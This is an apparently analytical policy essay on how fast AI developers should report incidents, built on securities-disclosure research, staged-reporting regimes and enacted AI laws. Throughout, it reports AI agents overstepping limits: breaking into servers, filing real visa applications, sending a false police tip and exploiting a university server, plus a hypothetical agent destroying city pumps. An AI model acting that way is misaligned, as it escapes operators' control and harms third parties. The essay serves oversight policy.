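An insider reporting a trade knows the date, price and number of shares at once, so *k* in the formula is very high and a two-day limit barely reduces accuracy. Some facts about AI incidents are nearly as easy to establish, such as an agent's login to a named organisation's server on a given day. Explaining why the agent did so is much harder, and Brochet's results are little help in judging how long that should take.

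The second reform concerned large shareholdings. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company, and may want to influence how it is run, must disclose the stake on a form called Schedule 13D. Since 1968 the deadline had been ten days. The SEC (2023) shortened it to five business days, arguing that technology had made the old limit needlessly long. It accepted that filers still needed some time to prepare an accurate form. In 2022 the median investor took ten days to file. About 34% of the forms arrived on the deadline, about 29% arrived late, and only about 29% would have met the new limit.

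Whether those extra days mattered depended on the kind of stake. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023) sorted more than 15,000 forms from 2011 to 2021 into two groups. One group, about a fifth of the forms, came mostly from investors who had built up a stake through a series of purchases, many of them activists who wanted to change how the company was run. The rest mostly followed mergers, share awards and similar events.

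The economists then looked at forms that investors filed exactly ten days after crossing the 5% threshold. In the first group, share prices still moved significantly after the fifth day, so a shorter limit would have given other shareholders useful news sooner. In the second group, prices hardly moved after the fifth day, possibly because the company had already announced the merger or other event. A shorter deadline helps only if the report contains something readers don't already know.

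By this standard, break-ins during private AI tests are good candidates for a short deadline, unless the victim has already made the important facts public.

In *Shrinking the 13D disclosure window will benefit non-activist investors*, Polk, Buchheit and colleagues (2024) predict that activists will profit less from delay under the new limit. They base this forecast on trading under the ten-day rule, so it doesn't show whether forms filed sooner are also worse.

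The main objection to the change was that delay can pay for useful work. An activist may spend months identifying a badly run company, and recovers the expense by buying shares before the price rises. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership*, SEC commissioner Peirce noted that the SEC itself accepted that the activist's information advantage generally came from its own spending or effort, and she saw little evidence that many other traders were exploiting the delay. The argument is reasonable for activists, because a very short limit could leave shareholders with fewer people looking for bad management. It does not apply to a developer that wants to delay an incident report, because the developer's knowledge concerns harm or danger from its own system, and keeping it private does not pay for any research that the public would otherwise lose.

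### Trading before the report comes out

While a company prepares its report, the people who know what it will contain can trade on that knowledge. In *The 8-K Trading Gap*, Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015) identified 15,419 Form 8-Ks where insiders traded between the event and the report. The trades earned an average abnormal return of 0.42%. Open-market purchases, which insiders seldom make because they already have so much tied up in their company, earned 1.63%. On a $1 million purchase, that is $16,300, much of which would have gone to the sellers had they known the news.

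Insiders know their companies well and might earn such profits at any time. Cohen and colleagues therefore also calculated what someone would have earned by knowing only that a company had just signed an important agreement with a customer or supplier. Buying on the day of signing and selling around the time of disclosure would have earned 0.35%. Insiders were more than 20% more likely to buy on the open market between signing and disclosure than at other times.

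The gains grew with the time between event and filing, with the average return rising as high as 1.95 percentage points above the market, according to Posner's summary of the study. The length of the gap may not be the cause, however. Cohen and colleagues point out that some insiders may delay a report to trade, while others may trade because they know a report is still days away. They also stress that their data don't show that any insider broke the law, and that some of the news may already have been public.

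Losses of this kind belong in *c*, the daily cost of delay, but they can also be reduced without shortening the deadline. Many companies already forbid insiders to trade in the weeks around earnings announcements, and Cohen and colleagues suggest extending these bans to the events that companies report on Form 8-K. Jackson, who later became an SEC commissioner, told a congressional hearing in 2019 that legislation should close the gap, according to Mondaq. If trading were the only harm from delay, a ban would be the better remedy, because the company would still have time to investigate.

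An AI incident may give the developer's staff valuable information about another company, as it did when OpenAI's staff knew of the flaw in JFrog's software. A trading ban that covered only the developer's shares would have been useless in that case, because OpenAI had none listed. The ban should also cover shares in listed suppliers, customers and victims, from the time the developer starts investigating until the facts are public.

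### What a missed deadline tells investors

A deadline also makes a missing report informative, because everyone knows when it was due. The clearest evidence for this comes from companies that are late with their quarterly or annual accounts.

A US listed company that can't file its accounts on time must submit a notice of late filing, called Form NT, no later than a day after the due date. In it, the company must explain the delay and state whether it expects to file within a grace period of five days for quarterly accounts or 15 for annual ones. The extension is automatic, and the SEC treats accounts filed within the grace period as on time.

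Bartov and Konchitchki (2017), in *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences*, examined 2,115 companies that missed a filing deadline for the first time. Their shares fell by 2.93% around the notice of late filing when quarterly accounts were late and by 1.96% when annual accounts were late. Shares fell even when the company promised to file within the grace period, which carries almost no legal penalty. Companies made this promise in 86% of the notices.

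Investors were right to be suspicious. Companies missed the grace period for 51% of late quarterly accounts and 25% of late annual ones. At the time of the notice, shares fell further in companies that later missed the grace period, whatever those companies had promised. Within two years, 16.2% of the late companies had stopped trading on their exchange for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9% of companies in general.

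Companies that blamed accounting problems for the delay were 41 days late on average, compared with 13 days for those that cited events such as staff turnover. Accounting problems also explain why investors reacted more strongly to late quarterly accounts than to late annual ones. Quarterly accounts need less detail and no audit, so a company that can't produce them on time may be in deeper trouble. Similarly, a regulator should worry more about a developer that misses the deadline for a one-page notice than about one that is late with a long study of causes.

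Investors reacted gradually, and the late companies' shares kept falling over the following year, though less so when the cause was an accounting problem. By contrast, a 1994 study that Bartov and Konchitchki discuss found no significant reaction except among companies more than 17 days late. It tracked returns from the day after the due date until the annual accounts appeared. The newer study measures returns in the days around the notice and leaves out companies that had been late before, so it is the better guide to what investors learn from a first missed deadline.

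Everybody knows when a company's quarterly accounts are due, but outsiders can't see that an AI incident report is late because they don't know that the incident occurred. A deadline therefore makes silence informative only if somebody other than the developer can learn that the deadline period has begun, such as the victim, the contractor who ran the test, or a regulator with access to the developer's incident log.

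### Allowing for good reasons to be late

Some companies can't meet tighter deadlines, and Bartov and Konchitchki cite evidence that late accounts became more common after the SEC shortened its filing deadlines between 2004 and 2007. But if a rule gives everyone enough time for the hardest case, many companies with easy cases will take all of that time too. Securities law mostly keeps the general deadline short and makes exceptions.

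The 2004 reform contained one such exception. According to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, a company that reported any of seven new items late had limited protection from fraud liability for the delay, and kept its right to use a short form when issuing new securities. This protection makes sense where the company must first judge whether the event is reportable. Another exception, which *Are Current Disclosures Current?* (2024) explains in relation to asset write-downs, lets companies delay disclosing certain events they discover while preparing their next quarterly or annual report. That exception is harder to copy for AI incidents, because the next scheduled report could be months away.

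The notice of late filing is the best model of the three. A developer that needs more time would have to say so before the deadline, give its reason and name a date. The regulator could then see which developers often ask for extensions and whether they keep to their dates. A grace period need not apply to the whole report. A developer may need three more weeks to explain an agent's behaviour, but it can usually meet the original deadline for telling a server's owner that the agent was on the server.

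A deadline counted in business days can also run longer than intended when it spans a weekend. If an event falls on a Tuesday, four business days end on the following Monday, six calendar days later. The extra days are harmless when markets are closed over the weekend, since investors can't trade on the news anyway. But AI agents and intruders with stolen passwords can continue to cause harm over a weekend, so a deadline for warning victims should be set in hours.

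### What share prices leave out of the calculation

The findings about how companies behave probably apply to AI developers, because filling in a form, getting legal approval and deciding how much to say are much the same whether the event is a bankruptcy or a break-in. A regulator can expect most developers to meet a deadline of a few days, many of them at the last moment and some with very little detail. It should be less confident that the reports will be accurate, because most securities deadlines concern events the company arranged itself, such as signing a contract. A developer may have to reconstruct an AI incident from the records of thousands of test runs, so more of its early reports will be wrong.

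Share prices are a much poorer guide to the harm delay causes, because most of the losses in these studies are transfers between investors. When an insider buys cheaply before good news, the seller loses roughly what the insider gains, and the company's factories and products are unaffected. But if an intruder uses a stolen password because nobody warned its owner, the loss may be far larger than the intruder's gain.

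Counting the losses that share prices leave out can make the best deadline much shorter. Suppose that each day of delay costs investors 2 and everyone else 8, with *k* at 0.2 and *F* at 100 as before. A regulator that estimated the cost of delay from share prices would choose a deadline of about 11.5 days, but the best deadline for society is about 3.5 days.

A wrong report can also harm other people, who might, for example, shut down a hospital system that was never at risk. If counting their losses doubled *F* to 200, the best deadline would be about seven days. A regulator would have to estimate both corrections from actual incidents, by recording when each victim was warned, how much damage came before the warning, and how often warnings were false.

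## Early notices, later updates and the deadlines now in force

A single deadline forces a developer to choose between a quick report and a complete one. Staged reporting removes much of that conflict by giving each part of the report its own deadline. The developer first sends a short notice of what it knows, followed by updates and then a full account.

### Two reports instead of one

The formula for the best deadline shows roughly how much staging can reduce readers' losses. Suppose readers lose 10 a day while they know nothing about an incident, 8 from not knowing that it happened and 2 from not knowing why. A mistake about what happened adds a loss of 20, and one about the cause adds 80. The investigation settles what happened quickly (*k* = 2) and the cause slowly (*k* = 0.2).

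If the developer can send only one report, it should do so after about 2.5 days, for a total expected loss of about 74. By then the victims have waited too long, and the stated cause still has a 61% chance of being wrong. If the developer can send two reports, it should send the first after about 19 hours and the second after about 10 days, which reduces the total expected loss to about 41.

Even when the first notice is sent at the best time, it has a 20% chance of being wrong. That is acceptable because precautions are often cheap. A company that can avoid a $100,000 loss by spending $10,000 on new passwords should act on any notice with more than a 10% chance of being right.

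Following an early notice with a fuller report helps only if readers treat the notice as provisional and the report arrives. Once a developer has met the urgent deadline and public attention has moved on, it has little reason to finish the later report, which is harder to write and more embarrassing. Later reports therefore need deadlines too.

### What each report should contain

A first notice should contain what its recipient needs in order to act. If an agent has entered a company's server, the company needs to know which server, when the agent got in, whether it still has access, which files or passwords it reached, and whom to call. The notice should mark each statement as confirmed or suspected and give a date for the next update. Motive, root cause and total damage can wait. OpenAI could have sent the Australian government such a notice about the Medicare portal in August 2026.

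An update should begin with what has changed, including corrections to earlier statements, newly discovered victims and whether the activity has stopped. If a developer replaces the old text without saying so, readers have to find the corrections themselves, and some will keep acting on the old version. A brief update is useful even when there is nothing new, because otherwise recipients can't tell whether the investigation is continuing.

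The final report should explain the sequence of events, the cause, which safeguards failed, and how the developer tested its repair. It should also give the dates when the developer first saw signs of the incident and first understood them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for much of this. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists a root cause analysis, the chain of events, patterns found in monitoring after release, and corrective measures.

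A developer can write such a report only if it has kept the evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance from October in which the US federal government asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. This work has to start with the first notice, because restarting a test may destroy the records needed to explain what happened.

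### Nuclear plants and network security

US nuclear plants have reported in stages since the 1980s. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an operator must report a declared emergency within an hour and various less urgent events within four or eight hours. Many of these events also require a written report on the cause and corrective action within 60 days. An operator can retract an early notice if later analysis finds that the event was not reportable. The Commission publishes the notices and marks any that are later retracted.

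The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers network security in sectors such as energy, health and transport, requires organisations to report significant incidents in three stages. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment of its severity within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning has to include little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation must send a progress report then and the final report once it has dealt with the incident.

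NIS2 is a closer model for AI than nuclear reporting because organisations reporting a cyber incident, like AI developers, often don't know at first what has happened. Nuclear operators work from a detailed list of reportable events and know their equipment well, so their early notices are probably more reliable than an AI developer's would be. But NIS2 has a much shorter record, since member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law.

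There is little evidence on how often first notices prove wrong. SEC filings on cyberattacks give a rough indication. At most a tenth of the companies that had reported an attack under the voluntary heading by May 2026 later publicly upgraded their first judgement, although companies have an obvious reason not to. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first statement was right that its agents had carried out the intrusion but probably wrong about why. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that first findings about what happened hold up longer than first findings about why.

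A low rate of corrections could mean that companies wait until they are certain before they report, so it would not prove that a staged system works well. A regulator should record how long each notice took and whether the company later changed it.

### The rules in force or enacted

Five sets of rules impose deadlines for reporting AI incidents, or soon will. For the American rules, the table draws on Gluck and on *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. Kodama and Chen quote California's reporting clause in full and summarise the EU Code.

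| Rule | Starting point | First deadline | Later reports | Recipient | Publicity | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None required | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual report from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
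| New York RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | None required | Office within the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notices as in California | Anonymised annual report from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in New York; KPMG gives only the time allowed | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | None listed by KPMG | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; 24-hour notices as in California | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual report from 2029 | Enacted mid-2026; outside audits from 1 January 2028 |
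| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the incident, or sooner if a link to the AI system is established or likely | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report if the first was incomplete; no fixed date | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | No duty to publish | With the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
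| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Code: awareness that the model was involved | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code: updates at least every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

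Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running power and water supplies. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 55, not Article 73, binds frontier developers directly.

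Only the Code sets dates for every stage. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to, so if an investigation takes two months, the state may have only what the developer knew in the first two weeks. However, the Code is voluntary, and Meta has not signed it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

None of the five rules requires notice to the victim. If a developer's agent broke into a server, the developer could meet every deadline in the table without telling the server's owner, although other laws or contracts might require it to. This is a serious omission because the victim usually loses the most from delay.

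SB 53 and the EU AI Act share other omissions, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Neither law requires reports of near misses or adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. Neither allows an incident to be treated as more urgent because its harm would be irreversible.

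California may soon change its rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. They would widen incident reporting and let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency.

### One incident under all five rules

A hypothetical incident shows how unevenly authorities learn about incidents under these rules. In 2028, a European company sells a control system for waterworks, built on an American developer's frontier model. At noon on day 0, the system's agent ignores its limits and runs a city's pumps until they are beyond repair. A district loses its water supply and a worker is injured, but the danger is over within an hour. Both companies know immediately that the model was responsible.

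The developer finds the cause on day 20 and finishes the repair on day 70. Each company sends every required report at the last permitted moment and volunteers nothing more. For simplicity, this example assumes that the developer has signed the Code, that it operates in all three states and that Illinois counts its 72 hours the same way New York does.

| Authority | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 15 | Day 60 |
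|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Nothing | What happened and which model was involved, from a notice on day 2 | No more than on day 3 | The cause and the state of the repair, from updates on days 30 and 58 |
| National market surveillance authority | Nothing | What the control system's maker knew on day 2 | Perhaps more, since the complete report has no fixed date | Probably the complete report |
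| New York and Illinois | Nothing | A short description | No more than on day 3 | No more than on day 3 |
| California | Nothing | Nothing | A short description | No more than on day 15 |

California's regulators would wait 12 days longer than New York's and still not learn the cause. A single late deadline improves a report only if the investigation finishes before that deadline. The AI Office would receive the final report by day 130, 60 days after the repair.

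Small changes to the case would greatly change who hears about the incident and when. If the pumps were still endangering people on day 1, the 24-hour rule would apply, and the police or another public safety body would hear that day. If the developer learned only on day 20 that its model was involved, its notice under the Code would not be due until day 22. The control system's maker would still have to report by day 2, so the AI Office could hear sooner if national authorities passed such reports on.

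Suppose the agent had instead broken into another company's server and injured nobody. The AI Office would receive a notice by day 5 if the breach was serious. The three states might receive nothing, because their definition of an incident may not cover such a break-in. Even by day 60, the server's owner might not know about the break-in.

### Federal demands in the United States

Until October 2026 the US government had no general process for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted in September that the White House had left public incident reporting out of its framework for AI companies. Congress had not passed a law on the subject either.

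In October, Anthropic reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

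Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created that week, said that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. The statement also did not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" meant after the event, its discovery or its confirmation.

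The effect of a reporting deadline would have depended on when it started. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and took more than a week to report them, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery. In another case, one of its models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic did not detect the tip for 72 days. The police heard in early October, so even instant notice after detection would have reached them only a few days earlier.

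The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Hoefer reports that the task force also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued more detailed guidance, with ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their central term, "control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The agencies exclude actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they involved no hacking.

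The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers much of what the state laws miss, but it is voluntary and sets no deadline in hours or days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, at the reporting stage developers should meet their existing legal duties, share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, give the public details as early as feasible.

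In TechRadar, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that train or test agents and neglected the organisations those agents harm. Mitiga sells to such organisations, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, the executive estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

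Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the visa case on 17 October as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. NIST also plans to study what information AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

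At a task force meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives milestones for audits, board reviews and internal controls, but no date for the reporting process. So in early December, developers faced a federal demand for immediate notice without a defined deadline.

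KPMG notes that all three state laws let developers follow federal reporting rules instead, but only if those rules are at least as strict. If the eventual federal process is voluntary, the state deadlines will probably stay in force.

### Notice at once or analysis first

Governments do not all seem to want the same thing from a first report, but some want immediate notice. Singapore asked for it, and its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, told The Straits Times that other countries had made the same request so that governments could follow events in real time. The US task force made a similar demand.

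OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that other governments prefer to receive a deep analysis first, but he did not name any. OpenAI had just apologised for a late report, so it had a reason to emphasise the demand for analysis. The preference is still plausible, because a government with few AI specialists may be unable to judge an alert that comes without analysis. It could close an important service or accuse another country over an incident that turns out to be minor. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline reflect a milder form of the same disagreement.

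Staged reporting, with a quick notice followed by a full report, can satisfy most of the demand for both early warning and analysis. A government that prefers analysis can set the notice aside until the full report arrives. Without the notice, a government that wants early warning would lose weeks it can't recover. The final report still needs to be thorough, even when the first notice was quick.

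Governments still have to decide how sure a developer must be before it sends the first notice. Lehane's test requires the company to be confident. That is too strict for a warning to a victim, because the victim can often protect itself with little effort. A notice that names another country as an attacker needs much stronger evidence, since a mistake could do lasting damage. A rule could require developers to report what they suspect their agents did, but to leave out accusations until they have confirmed them.

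Without binding rules, much of disclosure will depend on what each company agrees with each government. OpenAI is working with Australia on reporting protocols and says it supports international standards. Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that covers incident response. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. A country without such a law may get its notice late because the developer was not required to send it sooner.

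### Early notices as evidence in court

A candid report can be used against the company that wrote it. As Hoefer observes, it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to establish. Developers have some reason to worry because a new Justice Department group will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as described in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

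This argument supports a careful final report more than a late first notice. A notice that an agent entered a certain server on a certain day reveals little about fault, and both companies' logs may contain the same facts anyway. Delay also creates evidence, because internal messages may show that staff knew of the danger while the victim remained exposed.

Lawyers may still cut a notice down until it is useless, so some protection is worth considering. The most limited kind is confidentiality. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, while KPMG's comparison shows no such exemption for New York. An exemption keeps journalists and competitors from getting the reports from the state, but it does not necessarily stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. It also limits outside researchers to what appears in the annual summaries.

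A stronger protection keeps the report itself out of court, as the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does for the cyberattack reports it requires. Plaintiffs can still use logs, e-mails and other records that the company did not create solely for the report. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Neither law excuses whatever caused the incident, so companies still have a reason to prevent the next one.

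The proposals before the US task force in November went further, but accounts differ on whom they would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's account of the November meeting likewise refers to critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, that fear legal consequences if they come forward.

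On the narrower reading, the relief would help a hospital that an agent had broken into but not the agent's developer. That would be the better policy, because a victim with reasonable defences has done little wrong and its report may be the only sign of an incident the developer has missed. General relief for developers would weaken their reason to contain their agents.

Victims may also lose the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to carry out defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping law and supports sharing information about threats. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warned in November that the law would expire in December. If it lapses, companies may be slower to share the records that connect an intrusion to a developer's agents.

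The most sensible protection for developers would cover the text of a first notice if it arrived on time and its author did not know it was false. The underlying records would remain available to courts. Any notice sent while the protection applied should stay protected permanently. Lawsuits can begin years after an incident, so a lawyer would have little reason to advise candour if the protection ended after 12 months.

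## One report at a time or several together

A developer that runs thousands of tests may have several incidents to report in the same month. It can publish each report when it is ready, hold them all for a common date, or publish only totals. Readers learn about incidents later when reports are held, and totals also leave out the details of each incident. But both options give the developer less to write and readers fewer documents to open, which matters if most of the incidents are small.

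### The cost of a fixed release date

Suppose reports become ready at a steady rate and the developer publishes them together every *T* days. A report that is ready *u* days into the period waits *T* − *u* days. Every value of *u* is equally likely, so the average wait is *T*/2. Monthly release therefore adds an average of about 15 days to the time the investigation took, and quarterly release adds about 45. With quarterly release, one in ten reports waits more than 81 days.

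The harm this does depends on how fast a report loses its value. If the value halves every *h* days, the average share left on the release date is

*h*(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / (*T* ln 2).

| Release every | Value halves every 10 days | Value halves every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 79% | 99% |
| 30 days | 42% | 94% |
| 90 days | 16% | 85% |
| 180 days | 8% | 72% |

A warning about a stolen password probably loses value even faster than in the middle column, so nearly all of its value would be lost in a quarterly batch. A finding that regulators will use to revise their testing rules is closer to the right-hand column and would lose little.

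The average wait between an incident and its publication is a poor measure of a developer's conduct. Suppose a developer has one incident in the first month of a quarter, three in the second and eight in the third, all in the middle of the month. If it publishes them together at the end of the quarter, the average wait is 27.5 days. If the counts are reversed, the average is 62.5 days. A developer whose incidents are becoming more frequent would therefore seem to report more promptly than one whose incidents are becoming less frequent.

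### What a quarterly total hides

The same developer might publish only the total for the quarter, 12 incidents, which is consistent with 91 different sequences of monthly counts. From the total alone, a reader would guess four a month and expect about four the next month. If the reader also saw that the monthly counts were 1, 3 and 8, they would expect more and want to know what changed in the third month.

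The rise could be due to chance. If the true rate were constant, about one in twenty quarters with 12 incidents would show a spread at least this uneven. That is too little evidence to stop a company's tests, but enough to justify phoning the company. A regulator that had only the total would have no reason to call.

Readers of a batch of dated reports can still see the rise in incidents, but only once the quarter ends. With separate reports, they would have seen about four incidents in the first half of the third month, as many as in the previous two months combined.

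### When waiting is worthwhile

Every release involves some fixed work. Lawyers and engineers have to check it, and readers have to notice it, open it and decide whether it concerns them. Let *K* be the total burden of this work, *λ* the number of incidents per day, and *c* the harm done by each day that one finished report waits, in the same units as *K*. The next incident arrives after 1/*λ* days on average, so holding a report until then does an average of *c*/*λ* in harm and saves *K*. Holding it makes sense only if *c*/*λ* is less than *K*.

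Suppose *K* is 100 and an incident occurs every five days. If each day's delay in reporting a small incident does 1 unit of harm, waiting for the next report does 5 units of harm and saves 100. If each day's delay in reporting a serious incident does 50 units, waiting does 250 units of harm to save the same 100. The small incidents should therefore be batched, and the serious one should be reported immediately.

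The best interval between batches balances the cost of releases, *K*/*T* a day, against the cost of waiting, *λcT*/2 a day. The sum is smallest at

*T* = √(2*K*/(*λc*)),

which is about 32 days for the small incidents. But a developer may also count a day of bad headlines as a cost of each release. If that raises *K* from 100 to 1,000, its preferred interval rises to 100 days. Bad headlines are a cost to the developer and not to its readers, so a regulator setting the interval should leave them out.

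Several reports read together can also reveal a pattern. A single case of a model putting a file on a public website may be an odd mistake, but three cases in seven months suggest a recurring problem. This is a good reason to publish a regular review of past incidents, but a weak reason to withhold the individual reports until then, because readers can compare separate reports just as well if each gives the same basic facts.

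### Crowded days

Investors pay less attention to each announcement when many arrive at once. In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) sorted US quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to 2004 by the number of other companies that reported on the same day, and compared how strongly share prices responded to surprises. On busy days, prices and trading volume responded much less at first, and prices drifted further over the following weeks, evidently because investors were catching up late.

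The evidence that attention falls on busy days is firmer than the evidence for Friday releases, because deHaan and colleagues also found the drop when they measured attention directly. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh found that news from other industries distracted investors more than news from the company's own industry. If the same holds for AI incidents, a batch of related cases would lose less attention than a mixed one, and developers could group their reports by cause.

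The comparison is limited because the earnings announcements came from different companies, whereas a batch comes from one developer in one document, and a regulator whose job is to read it will probably read all of it. Journalists, however, have to choose which incidents to emphasise. When Anthropic reported a mixed group of incidents on 9 October 2026, Ghaffary's Bloomberg story was headlined *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The Business Times' headline was *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the tip being about a murder. Neither headline mentioned the most technically serious case, in which a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to run its own commands there.

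This research also doesn't show that readers would pay more attention to a steady stream of single reports. They might stop opening them, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Nobody has tested this for AI incidents. A regulator could do so cheaply by sending some subscribers separate notices and others a monthly batch, then asking both groups what they remember.

### Quarterly and half-yearly accounts

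Research on company accounts gives a more mixed picture of frequent reporting. *The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings* (Butler, Kraft and Weiss, 2007) compared US companies that reported quarterly with those that reported every six months, using 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973. It found little difference in how early their share prices reflected earnings. Prices did reflect earnings sooner when companies chose to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports, but not when the SEC forced them to switch.

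Companies that chose to report more often may have wanted to tell investors more, while those the SEC forced to do so may have supplied only the minimum. Between reports, investors could also learn about a company's sales from customers, newspapers and rivals. Outsiders have few such ways to learn what happens inside a private AI test, so the small effect that Butler, Kraft and Weiss found probably understates the value of frequent incident reports.

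*The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency* (Arif and De George, 2020) measured how shares in non-US companies that report every six months responded to earnings news from leading US companies in the same industry. The response was almost twice as strong in periods when the half-yearly companies published nothing of their own. Part of it reversed when they published their results, so investors had overreacted to the US companies' news. Readers of AI incident reports could easily make the same mistake by judging a silent developer by its rivals' latest disclosures.

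Frequent reporting can also discourage investment. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) followed US companies as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. These companies cut investment substantially compared with companies whose reporting frequency did not change at the time. The most likely explanation is that managers gave up long-term projects to protect the next set of results. However, *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment after the UK made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007.

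An AI developer could make its incident reports look better by searching its records less often or avoiding risky tests that would produce incidents, although it has no long-term project to sacrifice for that purpose. This risk arises mainly when developers publish incident counts that readers use to rank companies. A developer would have less reason to avoid searching if it also had to publish how many runs it had searched.

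In September 2025 President Trump called for an end to mandatory quarterly financial reports, and SEC chair Paul Atkins said the SEC would propose a rule change. Less frequent financial reports would be a poor precedent for batching AI incidents, because companies would still have to report important individual events on Form 8-K within days.

### The FDA's summary reports

Medical devices are the best example of what happens when a regulator lets companies combine incidents. Manufacturers in the United States normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, where doctors and researchers can search them.

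From the late 1990s the FDA also ran a programme called alternative summary reporting. A manufacturer could apply for an exemption from filing separate reports on problems the agency already understood well, and instead send a periodic list with one line per event. This saved work without losing much information, since FDA staff had little to learn from another description of a familiar fault.

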